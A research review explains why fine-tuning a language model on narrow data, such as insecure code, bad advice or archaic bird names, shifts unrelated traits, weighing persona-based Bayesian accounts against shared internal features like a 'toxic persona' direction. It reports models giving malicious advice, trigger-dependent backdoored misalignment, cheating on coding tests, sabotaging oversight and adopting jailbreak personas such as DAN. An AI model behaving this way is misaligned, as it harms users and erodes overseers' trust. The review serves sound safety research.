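# Why traits move together when a language model is fine-tuned: correlations in pretraining text or shared internal features

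## What trait entanglement is and what needs explaining

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model on a small, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to teach the model a task or a manner of answering, but it often changes more than they intended. Trait entanglement occurs when learning one trait from the examples also changes a second trait that none of them showed. A trait here is a disposition that shows across many situations, such as honesty, malice or sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear).

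The best-known case comes from an experiment that Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 short exchanges. In each exchange, a user asked for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The team then asked the fine-tuned models everyday questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) includes some of the answers. When asked about its wish, a model replied that it wished to kill humans who were dangerous to it. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, the reply suggested muffins laced with antifreeze.

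About 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to one selection of questions were misaligned, as were 5.9% of its answers to a larger set. Misaligned here means roughly that an answer showed malice towards people or recommended something illegal or plainly harmful. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning almost never answered like this. Betley's team named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

One control dataset kept the users' requests but replaced the insecure code with secure code. Models trained on it showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. Another kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models showed no misalignment either. In The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, Owain Evans, one of the researchers, concludes that intention matters and not just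 the code. The team also compared the insecure-code model with "jailbroken" models, which had been fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often than a jailbroken model did, yet gave more malicious answers to innocent questions, so a greater willingness to comply with harmful requests cannot alone explain its misalignment.

In at least one model, the legitimate framing used in the educational control confined misalignment to a certain context but did not eliminate it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and again found almost no misalignment on the plain questions. When they wrapped each question in text resembling the training requests, with a line about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed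 near zero under the same wrapping. In GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

### Terms

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. This stage, called *pretraining*, produces a *base model*. Given a multiplication problem and the first line of a worked solution, a base model will continue the solution, but it is not yet trained as an assistant. Fine-tuning on dialogues turns it into one, and further fine-tuning can then change the assistant, as Betley's team did.

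Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting text by and about people requires some model of those people. Continuing a speech by Barack Obama well, for example, requires a model of Obama. They call a character that a language model can simulate in this way a *persona*. *The Assistant* is the persona that answers users in ordinary chat. When a chatbot apologises for a mistake, the apology belongs to the Assistant roughly as a line in a play belongs to a character.

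As a language model processes text, it computes long internal lists of numbers called *activations*. Just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, a list of several thousand gives a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A *feature* is a direction in that space that represents a concept or trait. In a toy model with only two activations, rudeness might be the direction (1, 0), so ruder text would produce a larger first number.

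*Cosine similarity* measures how far two directions *u* and *v* point the same way:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, and is 0 for directions at right angles. The directions (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. According to a theorem in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), subtracting one trait's direction while keeping another trait is easiest when the two directions are at right angles or opposed, and becomes harder as their similarity rises.

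*Steering* means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs to see how its behaviour changes. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that adding a particular direction to GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and that subtracting it from the activations of misaligned versions of the model reduced such answers. *Ablation* removes a direction from the activations altogether. If *r* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* the activations, ablation replaces *h* with *h* − (*h* · *r*) *r*. In the toy model, ablating rudeness turns activations of (3, 4) into (0, 4), so any later computation that relied on the first number receives 0 instead of 3.

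### Entanglement, copying and damage

To test whether traits A and B are entangled, researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on a dataset that demonstrates A but not B, and another copy on matched data without A. They then measure B in both copies, on prompts unlike the training prompts. A and B are entangled, for that model and dataset, if the two measurements differ. Entanglement need not be symmetric. For example, training on insecure code might make a model more malicious, while training on malice might not change how secure its code is.

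Copying a trait from the training data differs from trait entanglement, even when the copied trait spreads widely. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts too. Every training example showed both habits, which explains why the model acquired both. The insecure-code data, by contrast, contains no threats, so copying doesn't explain threats from a model trained on it.

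The educational control gives a sharper test because its answers match the insecure ones. If a model were learning only to copy the surface of those answers, the two datasets should change it in much the same way. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, checked this on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, by computing gradients, which show how a training example would shift the model's parameters. Gradients tended to be similar within a dataset, but between datasets they were often at right angles or pointed in opposite directions. The opposition should be read with caution because Giordani centred the gradients on their mean before comparing them, and subtracting a mean taken over both datasets would by itself push the two groups apart. It is safer to conclude that the requests change what the model learns from identical answers, which is enough to rule out pure copying. Surface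 form still has some influence, since the insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in the format of code.

If fine-tuning had simply damaged the model, it should ramble and make mistakes everywhere, and a grader might mistake some of this for malice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) guarded against this error when they repeated the work at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used 44 prompts and a stricter grader than Betley's, replaced incoherent answers with new ones, and read through high-scoring answers themselves. They also built datasets of bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, each paired with good advice on the same subject. Only the bad advice produced broad misalignment. A GPT-4o trained to give wrong answers about cars responded to a request for quick money with a fluent list that began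 with robbing a bank.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none for boredom on a road trip. The model scored as well as it had before fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. This result rules out a general decline in quality, but the researchers ran the test without mentioning fish, so quality may still have dropped in the context where the misalignment appears.

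Entanglement and general damage to the model aren't always cleanly separate. When Wang and colleagues trained models on flawed data written by humans, they got broad misalignment only where the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Some reported cases of entanglement may well be partly damage.

### Two explanations

The text-correlation explanation is that a model learns from pretraining text which traits go together in people. In novels, news reports and forum threads, someone who quietly plants a security hole in a stranger's program is more likely than the average programmer to wish others ill, and a model that predicts such text well has learned that association. Marks and colleagues propose asking, of any training example, what sort of character would give this output in response to that input. Training then makes the Assistant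 more like that character, including in its other traits. This idea can be stated precisely in terms of Bayesian inference. It accounts for the educational control, because a person who writes vulnerable code for a teacher who asked for it is being helpful. It also applies to traits that have nothing to do with malice. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, and a nineteenth-century writer would do both.

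According to the shared-feature explanation, traits move together because the model produces them partly through the same internal features. If insecure code and hostile remarks both depend partly on one direction in the model's activations, or on two directions with a high cosine similarity, training that strengthens the first behaviour will tend to strengthen the second. This can happen without the model drawing any conclusion about anyone's character. OpenAI's steering result supports this explanation, since a single direction could both cause misalignment in a normal model and reduce it in fine-tuned ones.

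Both explanations could be true of the same case, though people sometimes argue as if they were competitors. Correlations in text are a cause in the data, while shared features are a mechanism in the model. If traits go together in text, pretraining could give them a common feature, and fine-tuning could then move them together through that feature. OpenAI's researchers found a hint of this when they looked for the pretraining text that most strongly activated their direction. They found quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and a fictional villain. Marks and colleagues count this direction as evidence for their view about personas.

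Either explanation can also hold without the other. Because a model has limited capacity, it might store two traits in overlapping directions even though no text connects them. Fine-tuning would then entangle traits that no plausible character combines. Or the text might connect two traits that the model represents separately, and fine-tuning would raise each through its own feature. The explanations therefore call for different experiments. Researchers can change the text and see whether the entanglement changes, or keep the text the same, block the shared direction and see whether the second trait still changes.

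### What an explanation has to account for

A good explanation should account for which traits move, because training on bad behaviour doesn't always cause broad misalignment, and some apparently innocent data does. Wang and colleagues trained models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and got misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Popular tastes had no such effect. They suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in the odd preferences. That may be right, but it would make entanglement hard to predict from which traits seem related to a human reader.

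The strength of the effect also varies considerably. Betley's team saw little misalignment after training on 500 distinct examples of insecure code, but a strong effect with 6,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed less misalignment than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the question asked for code. Another group trained on bad medical and financial advice and reached a misalignment rate of 40%. Rates from different laboratories are hard to compare because the questions and graders differ, but the variation within Betley's own experiments by itself needs an explanation.

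A theory of entanglement should also explain which traits rise, which fall and which barely change. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a multiple-choice personality test of a model in which training had linked an invented word to unsafe behaviour. The model took the test with and without that word in its instructions. With the word present, scores for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy rose almost to the top of the scale. Conscientiousness and agreeableness fell, extraversion and neuroticism rose, and openness hardly moved. This pattern is harder to explain than a uniform rise in undesirable traits, for which a single axis from good to bad would be enough.

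Even the same trait can move in different directions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) studies training by reward, where a trait that the reward doesn't target can rise or fall depending on whether it accompanies rewarded answers. In the paper's test, a small model was rewarded only for correct arithmetic, but each question came with a user's hint. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. This is a borderline case under the definition above, because the model's own training answers displayed the hint-following.

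Finally, an explanation has to cover the cases where traits don't move, or where the movement stays hidden. Betley's team trained some models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. Those models gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. The explanation therefore has to account not only for the Assistant's malice after fine-tuning, but also for why it depended on a trigger in these models and on talk of the sea in the fish-recipe model.

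## The explanation from correlations in text

### Predicting who is writing

The idea that predicting text requires some model of its writer predates the discovery of emergent misalignment. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates it with an essay that opens by promising the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so to continue the essay well, a language model needs some estimate of what else a person with that belief would believe, rather than what most people think about vegetables.

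Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including propositions that contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labels for author type. A simple classifier recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth position in an article. When Andreas set the internal state to its average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time. He claims only that real language models sometimes infer an author's beliefs and intentions, approximately and in part.

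In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that a model trained to predict text is best seen as a simulator that can run many characters and shouldn't be identified with any one of them.

### The persona selection model

Andreas described what a model infers from the text in its context. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so its effects persist in conversations that contain none of the training examples. Marks and colleagues extend Andreas's idea to fine-tuning and call the result the *persona selection model*. They don't claim that its ideas are original, and they credit Andreas and janus, among others.

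On this account, the characters that a model can simulate after pretraining are hypotheses about who the Assistant is, some more probable than others. Training on an example with input *x* and output *y* makes characters who would answer *x* with *y* more probable and others less probable. The Assistant's answers to unrelated questions then reflect the new probabilities.

This is Bayes' rule applied to characters. For a character type *c* and a set *D* of *n* training examples,

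P(*c* | *D*) ∝ P(*c*) × P(*y*₁ | *x*₁, *c*) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*ₙ, *c*)

P(*c*), the prior, is the probability of that type before fine-tuning. Each other factor is a likelihood, the probability that a character of that type would give that answer. The sign ∝ means that the products must still be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant is ethical with probability 0.98, careless with probability 0.015 and malicious with probability 0.005. An ethical programmer leaves an unrequested security hole in 1% of answers, a careless one in 30% and a malicious one in 60%. After a single insecure answer, multiplying each probability by the matching rate gives 0.0098, 0.0045 and 0.003, which sum to 0.0173. The probability that the Assistant is malicious is now 0.003/0.0173, or about 0.17, up from 0.005.

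To get the expected rate of a second trait, take each type's rate for that trait, weight it by the type's new probability, and add up:

P(harmful answer | *D*) = Σ P(*c* | *D*) × P(harmful answer | *c*)

Suppose ethical and careless characters answer an innocent question with harmful advice one time in a thousand, and malicious characters do so three times in ten.

| Insecure examples | Ethical | Careless | Malicious | Expected rate of harmful advice |
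|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 17% |
| 5 | under 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 27% |

None of the five examples contains harmful advice, but they make a malicious character likely. Because malicious characters give such advice, the expected rate of harmful advice rises about a hundredfold.

The same rule applies to the educational control in Betley's study. When a teacher asks for insecure code, all three types might supply it 90% of the time. The likelihoods are then equal, so they cancel when the probabilities are rescaled, and each type keeps its original probability. Inoculation prompting uses this effect by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts.

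Bayes' rule can also explain why misalignment sometimes stays within one context. Most recipes in the fish-recipe data were harmless, and a cook who wanted to poison people in general would have made many of those dangerous too. The harmless recipes are therefore evidence against general malice and for a character who is dangerous only where fish come up. Marks and colleagues allow for an Assistant that varies with context like this. But few people in any text poison only fish dishes, so the prior for such a character must be tiny. The theory also becomes hard to refute if it can always add another context-bound character.

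Some of the better evidence for the persona selection model is that training on descriptions of a character, without demonstrations, can change how a model responds as that character. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although no training example showed Pangolin doing so.

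### Careless programmers

In the worked example, careless programmers are three times as common as malicious ones. In the online discussion of the essay, one commenter argued that the real gap is far wider, and that this undermines the explanation. Secure code is hard to write. Untrained developers leave databases open to attack every day, and public repositories are full of old code and private scripts that nobody meant to be secure. If most insecure code comes from well-meaning people, a model trained on it should become a worse programmer and otherwise stay the same. The commenter said that if Betley's team had found this, supporters of the persona selection model would have counted it as a success, and wanted them to make surprising predictions in advance.

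One of the essay's authors replied that the training data don't look like ordinary mistakes. In about a sixth of the examples, by the author's estimate, the assistant adds an unrequested command that gives every user of a machine full access to a file. In another example, picked at random, a user building a telehealth app has left a gap in a program that receives insurance details, and the assistant fills it with a decoding function. The function's documentation warns, in a red box, against using it on data from an untrusted source. The commenter conceded that the file command is harder to justify but pointed out that developers do use it when they just want to get rid of error messages.

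If we swap two numbers in the worked example, the careless programmer leaves a security hole in 60% of answers and the malicious one in 30%. After five insecure examples, the Assistant is then careless with probability 0.99 and malicious with probability 0.01. The expected rate of harmful advice is 0.4%, barely above its starting value. The priors are the same in both versions, so they can't explain the difference between 27% and 0.4%.

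After *n* examples, the odds of malice against carelessness are the prior odds multiplied by *r*ⁿ, where *r* is the chance that a malicious programmer gives an insecure answer divided by the chance that a careless one does. If careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by a thousand to one and *r* is 2, ten examples make the two explanations about equally likely. If *r* is 0.5, no number of examples will. The large number of careless developers that the commenter points to therefore affects only how much data it takes for malice to become the more likely explanation, provided that *r* is above 1. Whether *r* is above 1 depends on what the examples look like, so the argument about file permissions matters more than the argument about base rates.

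Two features of the data affect *r*. The assistant's code has a security hole in every example, and even a sloppy programmer gets things right some of the time. But the multiplication treats each example as new evidence, and a programmer with one bad habit, such as always opening up file permissions, will repeat it indefinitely, so the hundredth instance adds little evidence to the first. The more of the dataset a few habits could explain, the more the prior matters. Researchers could estimate *r* before any fine-tuning by giving a base model the training requests along with a description of a careless or a malicious programmer, then comparing the probabilities it assigns to the insecure answers. That would be the kind of advance prediction the commenter asked for.

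The author also argued for comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, because this removes the effect of how common malice was to begin with. That comparison helps only if the increase in malice is large. Even with the numbers swapped, the probability of malice is twice its prior after five examples and doesn't fall below the prior until the seventh.

In reply to the charge of hindsight, the author said that a null result would not have been strong evidence against the theory, though it would be wrong to count it as support. Bayes' rule allows a result to support a theory strongly even if its absence would count only weakly against it, provided the result is unlikely either way but less unlikely if the theory is true. Suppose someone gives the persona selection model even odds, and thinks that insecure code would cause broad misalignment with probability 0.3 if the model is right and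 0.05 if it is wrong. Seeing the misalignment should raise their confidence to 86%, while not seeing it should lower it only to 42%. The weak point is the 0.3, because nobody in the exchange could produce a forecast from before the experiment.

### Old names for birds

Malice is also a poor test case because it might spread when fine-tuning weakens a general habit of good behaviour, without the model inferring anything about a character. The bird-name experiment, which Betley and several colleagues reported in December 2025, avoids this problem because using archaic names for birds is harmless. After fine-tuning, the model answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming, for example, that the United States has 38 states.

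The United States had 38 states from 1876 to 1889. A damaged model might get the number wrong, but damage wouldn't make a number that was once right more likely than other wrong numbers. Copying doesn't explain the answer either, because the training data was about birds. The remaining explanation is that the author's period links the training data to the answer.

The prior for a nineteenth-century author must be low, since there is far more modern text than surviving text from that time. Under Bayes' rule, a few examples can outweigh this prior. Suppose that one author in 10,000 is from the nineteenth century, and that such authors use the old name half the time while modern authors use it one time in a thousand. Each use of the old name multiplies the odds of a nineteenth-century author by 500. The probability of a nineteenth-century author is therefore about 5% after one example and 96%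 after two.

The commenter who raised the base-rate objection also applied it here, suggesting that some obscure online group might use old bird names for fun and have written more than everyone in the 1800s did. The commenter admitted that this was a stretch without an actual example of such a group. Modern enthusiasts for old bird names would also know the current number of states, so their writing would not explain why the model gives an outdated one.

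The same group trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of *Terminator 2*, the machine that protects people. When told the year was 1984, in which the first film takes place, the model behaved like the murderous Terminator of that film. The fine-tuning data included only the good version, so the connection between the year and the killer must have come from pretraining text about the films.

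Both results are strong evidence that correlations in text determine which traits move together. They provide much less evidence about how the model stores those correlations, because a single internal direction for "belongs to the nineteenth century" would produce the same answers about birds and states.

### An evil character and wrong advice

If fine-tuning examples work as evidence about a character, examples that reveal the character openly should have a larger effect than examples that leave it in doubt. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, using two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They had GPT-5, instructed to be an evil assistant that shows overt malice, answer users' questions about health, careers and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions for each subject. For comparison they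 used OpenAI's dataset of incorrect advice, in which the motive is unstated.

The evil data produced far more misalignment in both models than the incorrect advice, which produced close to zero. Incorrect advice lowered scores across subject areas on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while the evil data left them almost unchanged. Su and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment comes from a shift in character rather than from corrupted knowledge.

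Their results fit the Bayesian account fairly well. Hardly any ethical or careless person voices open malice, so one evil answer is worth many wrong ones as evidence. Wrong advice points at least as much to ignorance, and a model that had come to treat the Assistant as ignorant would do worse on a knowledge test. (So would a model that had simply been damaged.)

But the comparison is less informative about entanglement than it seems. The evil data already displays the trait the researchers measured, so the trait's spread to new subjects is closer to copying. The incorrect advice is the proper test, and there the effect nearly vanished, even though incorrect advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Model size can't fully explain the difference, because Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, worked with a version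 of the same Qwen model that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. The judge that Su and colleagues used counted only clear intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, which may have hidden part of the effect. Differences between the sets of bad advice may also matter.

### Whose correlations count

The persona selection model is not specific about which text the priors come from. Real programmers who leave security holes are mostly careless, but when a novel mentions a security hole, a character has usually planted it. If the priors about the Assistant come from thrillers as well as code repositories, they will make malice more probable than it is among real programmers who leave security holes.

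Writing about AI may matter more than either, because one of the first things fine-tuning teaches the model is that the Assistant is an AI. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and they wrote the start of its reasoning, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but an AI that fills the world with them is a common example in writing about AI takeover. The phrase supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the test shows only where the model got the content of that goal.

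Wang and colleagues found something similar in a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, after rewarding it for incorrect advice. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes named the character it was adopting, such as "AntiGPT" or "DAN". DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a persona that users invented to get chatbots to break their rules. In these cases the model adopted the character of a misbehaving chatbot, although a model that has learned to give bad advice about cars, for example, could have adopted that of a crooked mechanic instead.

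In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for sources more systematically. They searched one million web documents for the text most closely connected with internal features that cause emergent misalignment in open models. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency, which shows what kind of text the features respond to. To learn whether a model would behave differently without those stories, researchers have to change the training text, as Tice and colleagues did with writing about AI.

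The answer affects what to expect from future models. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, worries that emergent misalignment could become far worse once models class themselves as superhuman AIs. Characters in that category are, on the whole, much nastier than the helpful professionals the Assistant now resembles.

### Is fine-tuning Bayesian?

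The worked example assumes that fine-tuning changes probabilities as Bayes' rule would. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) warns against taking this for granted. In controlled tasks, trained models can come close to the exact Bayesian answer when they predict from evidence in a prompt. This doesn't show that gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters during training, is itself a form of Bayesian updating.

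Fine-tuning clearly needs far more data than the worked example implies. In that example five insecure answers are enough, yet Betley's team saw little misalignment after 500 distinct ones and a strong effect only with 6,000. A supporter could reply that each example counts for much less than a full observation. If every example carries a thousandth of its nominal weight, 500 examples amount to half an observation and 6,000 to six. The expected rates of harmful advice are then about 1% and 29%, which looks much like what happened. But the figure of a thousandth doesn't follow from the persona selection model, and a number chosen to fit the result can't also be evidence for the theory. Repetition causes a related problem. Su and colleagues trained on their data three times, as is common in fine-tuning. To a Bayesian, the second and third passes contain no new evidence, but gradient descent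 keeps changing the model.

Nadaf tried to separate inference about an author from what he calls accumulation, in which training on a narrow task happens to alter directions that also govern other behaviour. He computed the first update that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct would receive when trained on insecure code, and the first update for the same code paired with an educational request. He then measured how far each would shift the model's preference towards misaligned answers on 75 groups of unrelated questions. The update without the educational request shifted it further in 69% of the groups. Since the code was identical, the difference must come from the request, as the inference account predicts.

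However, that difference was only about 7% of the shift the two versions shared. By a comparable measure, an update on harmless chat pushed more strongly towards misaligned answers than an update on insecure code did, which makes little sense if the update reflects evidence of malice. After 375 steps of training, a judge rated 1.8% to 5.2% of the insecure-code models' answers as misaligned, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the educational models' answers. This reverses the order Betley's team found, although the rates are low.

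Another of Nadaf's results fits the inference account better. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects produced more broad misalignment than the combined effects of the individual subjects could explain. Someone who gives bad medical advice may just know little about medicine, but someone who gives bad advice on many subjects probably has a more general failing. These results all come from one model of moderate size.

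Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, and compared how often the trait appeared on that subject and on others. They converted each rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For each pair of subjects, the converted rates lay close to a straight line, which was mostly the same across models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along the line. These results seem to favour a single underlying character, since one would expect them if training raised a single quantity, such as the probability of an unsafe character, that governs behaviour on every subject.

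The line changed, however, when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only a few of the network's layers, the successive stages of its computation. For models trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. If a model starts with unsafe rates of 50% on medicine and 16% on do-it-yourself questions, and training raises the medical rate to 84%, the other rate rises to about 36% with a slope of 0.63 and about 26% with a slope of 0.37. The examples, and their value as evidence about a character, are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the network processes them. With sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

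## The explanation from shared internal features

Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment with different layers indicated that how far a trait spreads depends partly on how the network stores and uses it. The shared-feature explanation is based on how traits are stored, and it can refer to either of two mechanisms.

One possibility is that the traits share an upstream feature. The model has a direction for a kind of character, such as a toxic one, and later layers use it when they produce threats, lies or advice to commit crimes. On this view, fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens the direction because a toxic character is more likely to write such code. The other behaviours then become more likely too.

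The other mechanism is overlap between the directions that represent each trait. In this case, insecure code and hostility each have their own direction, with no character feature behind them, but the two directions are partly aligned, so pushing the model along one also pushes it some way along the other.

An upstream feature can link traits even when their directions are at right angles, and steering that feature should move all of them. If traits are linked because their directions overlap, changing one should change another by an amount that depends on the angle between them, and traits at right angles should not affect each other. A model could have both mechanisms.

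### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles to one another. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, has 4,096 dimensions at each layer and probably needs to represent many more concepts than that. It can do so by using directions that are not all at right angles, which is called *superposition*. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that stores six features in two dimensions. Features that often occur together end up in neighbouring directions, while features that rarely do can point in opposite directions.

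Superposition causes interference, because anything that reads one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours. The interference can be slight in a space with many dimensions. Two directions chosen at random in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. A similarity of 0.2 between two traits is therefore far above chance, although the directions are still 78 degrees apart.

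Superposition also makes activations hard to read, since many combinations of features could have produced the same numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover the combination. It is a small separate network that turns the activations *h* into a much longer list *f*, and then rebuilds *h* from that list:

*f* = σ(*W*ₑ *h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

The function σ sets small or negative values to zero. The autoencoder is trained to make *ĥ* close to *h*, with a penalty on the total size of the entries in *f* so that only a few are active at once. Each column of *W*_d is a direction *d*ᵢ in the model's activation space, and *h* is roughly the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its entry in *f*. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts on which its entry is largest. The features depend on how many entries *f* has and how heavy the penalty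 is, so a sparse autoencoder gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, which may not be the one the model uses.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for what changed inside GPT-4o during fine-tuning. They trained it on middle-layer activations recorded while the model processed pretraining text, because they assumed that the features that matter for generalisation form during pretraining. They then ran the original GPT-4o and the fine-tuned versions on their 44 evaluation prompts, and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose in the misaligned models.

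A feature that rises along with misalignment might only be a symptom of it. To look for causes, the researchers took the top 1,000 features and added each one's direction to the original model's activations, adjusting the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", is the direction from OpenAI's steering experiments described earlier. It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and, in chat logs, to jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character. Steering towards it makes the model answer like a comically evil villain.

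The team picked these features because they cause misalignment, so the fact that they cause it is partly a result of how they were chosen. Subtracting the toxic persona feature from models that fine-tuning had already misaligned is a better test. OpenAI reports that this removed almost all misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but left more of it in the model trained on bad legal advice. If bad training data caused bad behaviour only through this feature, subtracting it should have worked as well on the legal model.

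For training on the narrow task to strengthen an upstream feature, the feature must also be involved in that task. When the researchers repeated their ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the evaluation prompts, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100 of 2.1 million. So the feature is more active in the fine-tuned model both when it processes its training material and when it answers unrelated questions.

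The toxic persona feature also became more active before the behaviour changed. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad data made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. In GPT-4o models that had learned to cheat on coding tests, the feature was also more active while the score was zero. These results may mean that a common cause has to pass some threshold before it affects behaviour. They also mean that a rise in the feature's activity is not enough to produce misaligned answers.

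Reinforcement learning provides a different kind of evidence for shared features. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model imitates whole answers, which might carry subtle traces of the malicious instructions used to write them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives only a score. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding o3-mini for incorrect answers still made it broadly misaligned. They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it that training can strengthen. A few bits of feedback per answer could strengthen an existing feature much more easily than they could create a malicious character.

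### More than one persona

The toxic persona doesn't control every kind of misbehaviour. Steering GPT-4o with it made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make its answers less accurate. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce their accuracy. Most of the other features in the top ten also concern sarcasm or fiction, including one that responds to long passages of deliberately terrible advice. These features have directions more alike than those of random features, though none are duplicates.

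This variety helps explain why different datasets produce different side effects. Compared with GPT-4o models trained on subtly wrong advice, those trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong advice instead strengthened a feature for understatement. Wang and colleagues did only one training run per dataset for this comparison. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched any single feature, so several upstream features seem to contribute, in proportions that depend on the data.

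Misalignment may also come from losing good features. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, steered misaligned models with features from the other end of the ranking. The features that best restored good behaviour were related to answering questions and giving advice, and the most effective one responded to explanatory and instructional text. The researchers suggest that misaligned personas drive the bad behaviour while these features protect against it. If so, fine-tuning could make a model more malicious by weakening the protective features, even without strengthening the malicious ones.

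### Undoing 6,000 examples with 120

Wang and colleagues also took a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. OpenAI reports that 120 examples of secure code brought the misalignment score back to zero, though a summary table in the paper gives 200. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 steps. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

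This speed is hard to explain with a literal Bayesian account. In the earlier worked example, an insecure answer multiplied the odds of a malicious character over an ethical one by 60, and a secure answer would multiply them by about 0.4. Canceling 6,000 insecure answers would then take about 27,000 secure ones. Treating each example as a thousandth of an observation doesn't help, because it weakens the evidence on both sides equally. A feature that training can turn up or down explains the speed better. Gradient descent moves a model only as far as it must to fit the data, so the later insecure examples may have pushed the feature little further than the earlier ones. A Bayesian account could give newer evidence more weight, but that would be an additional assumption.

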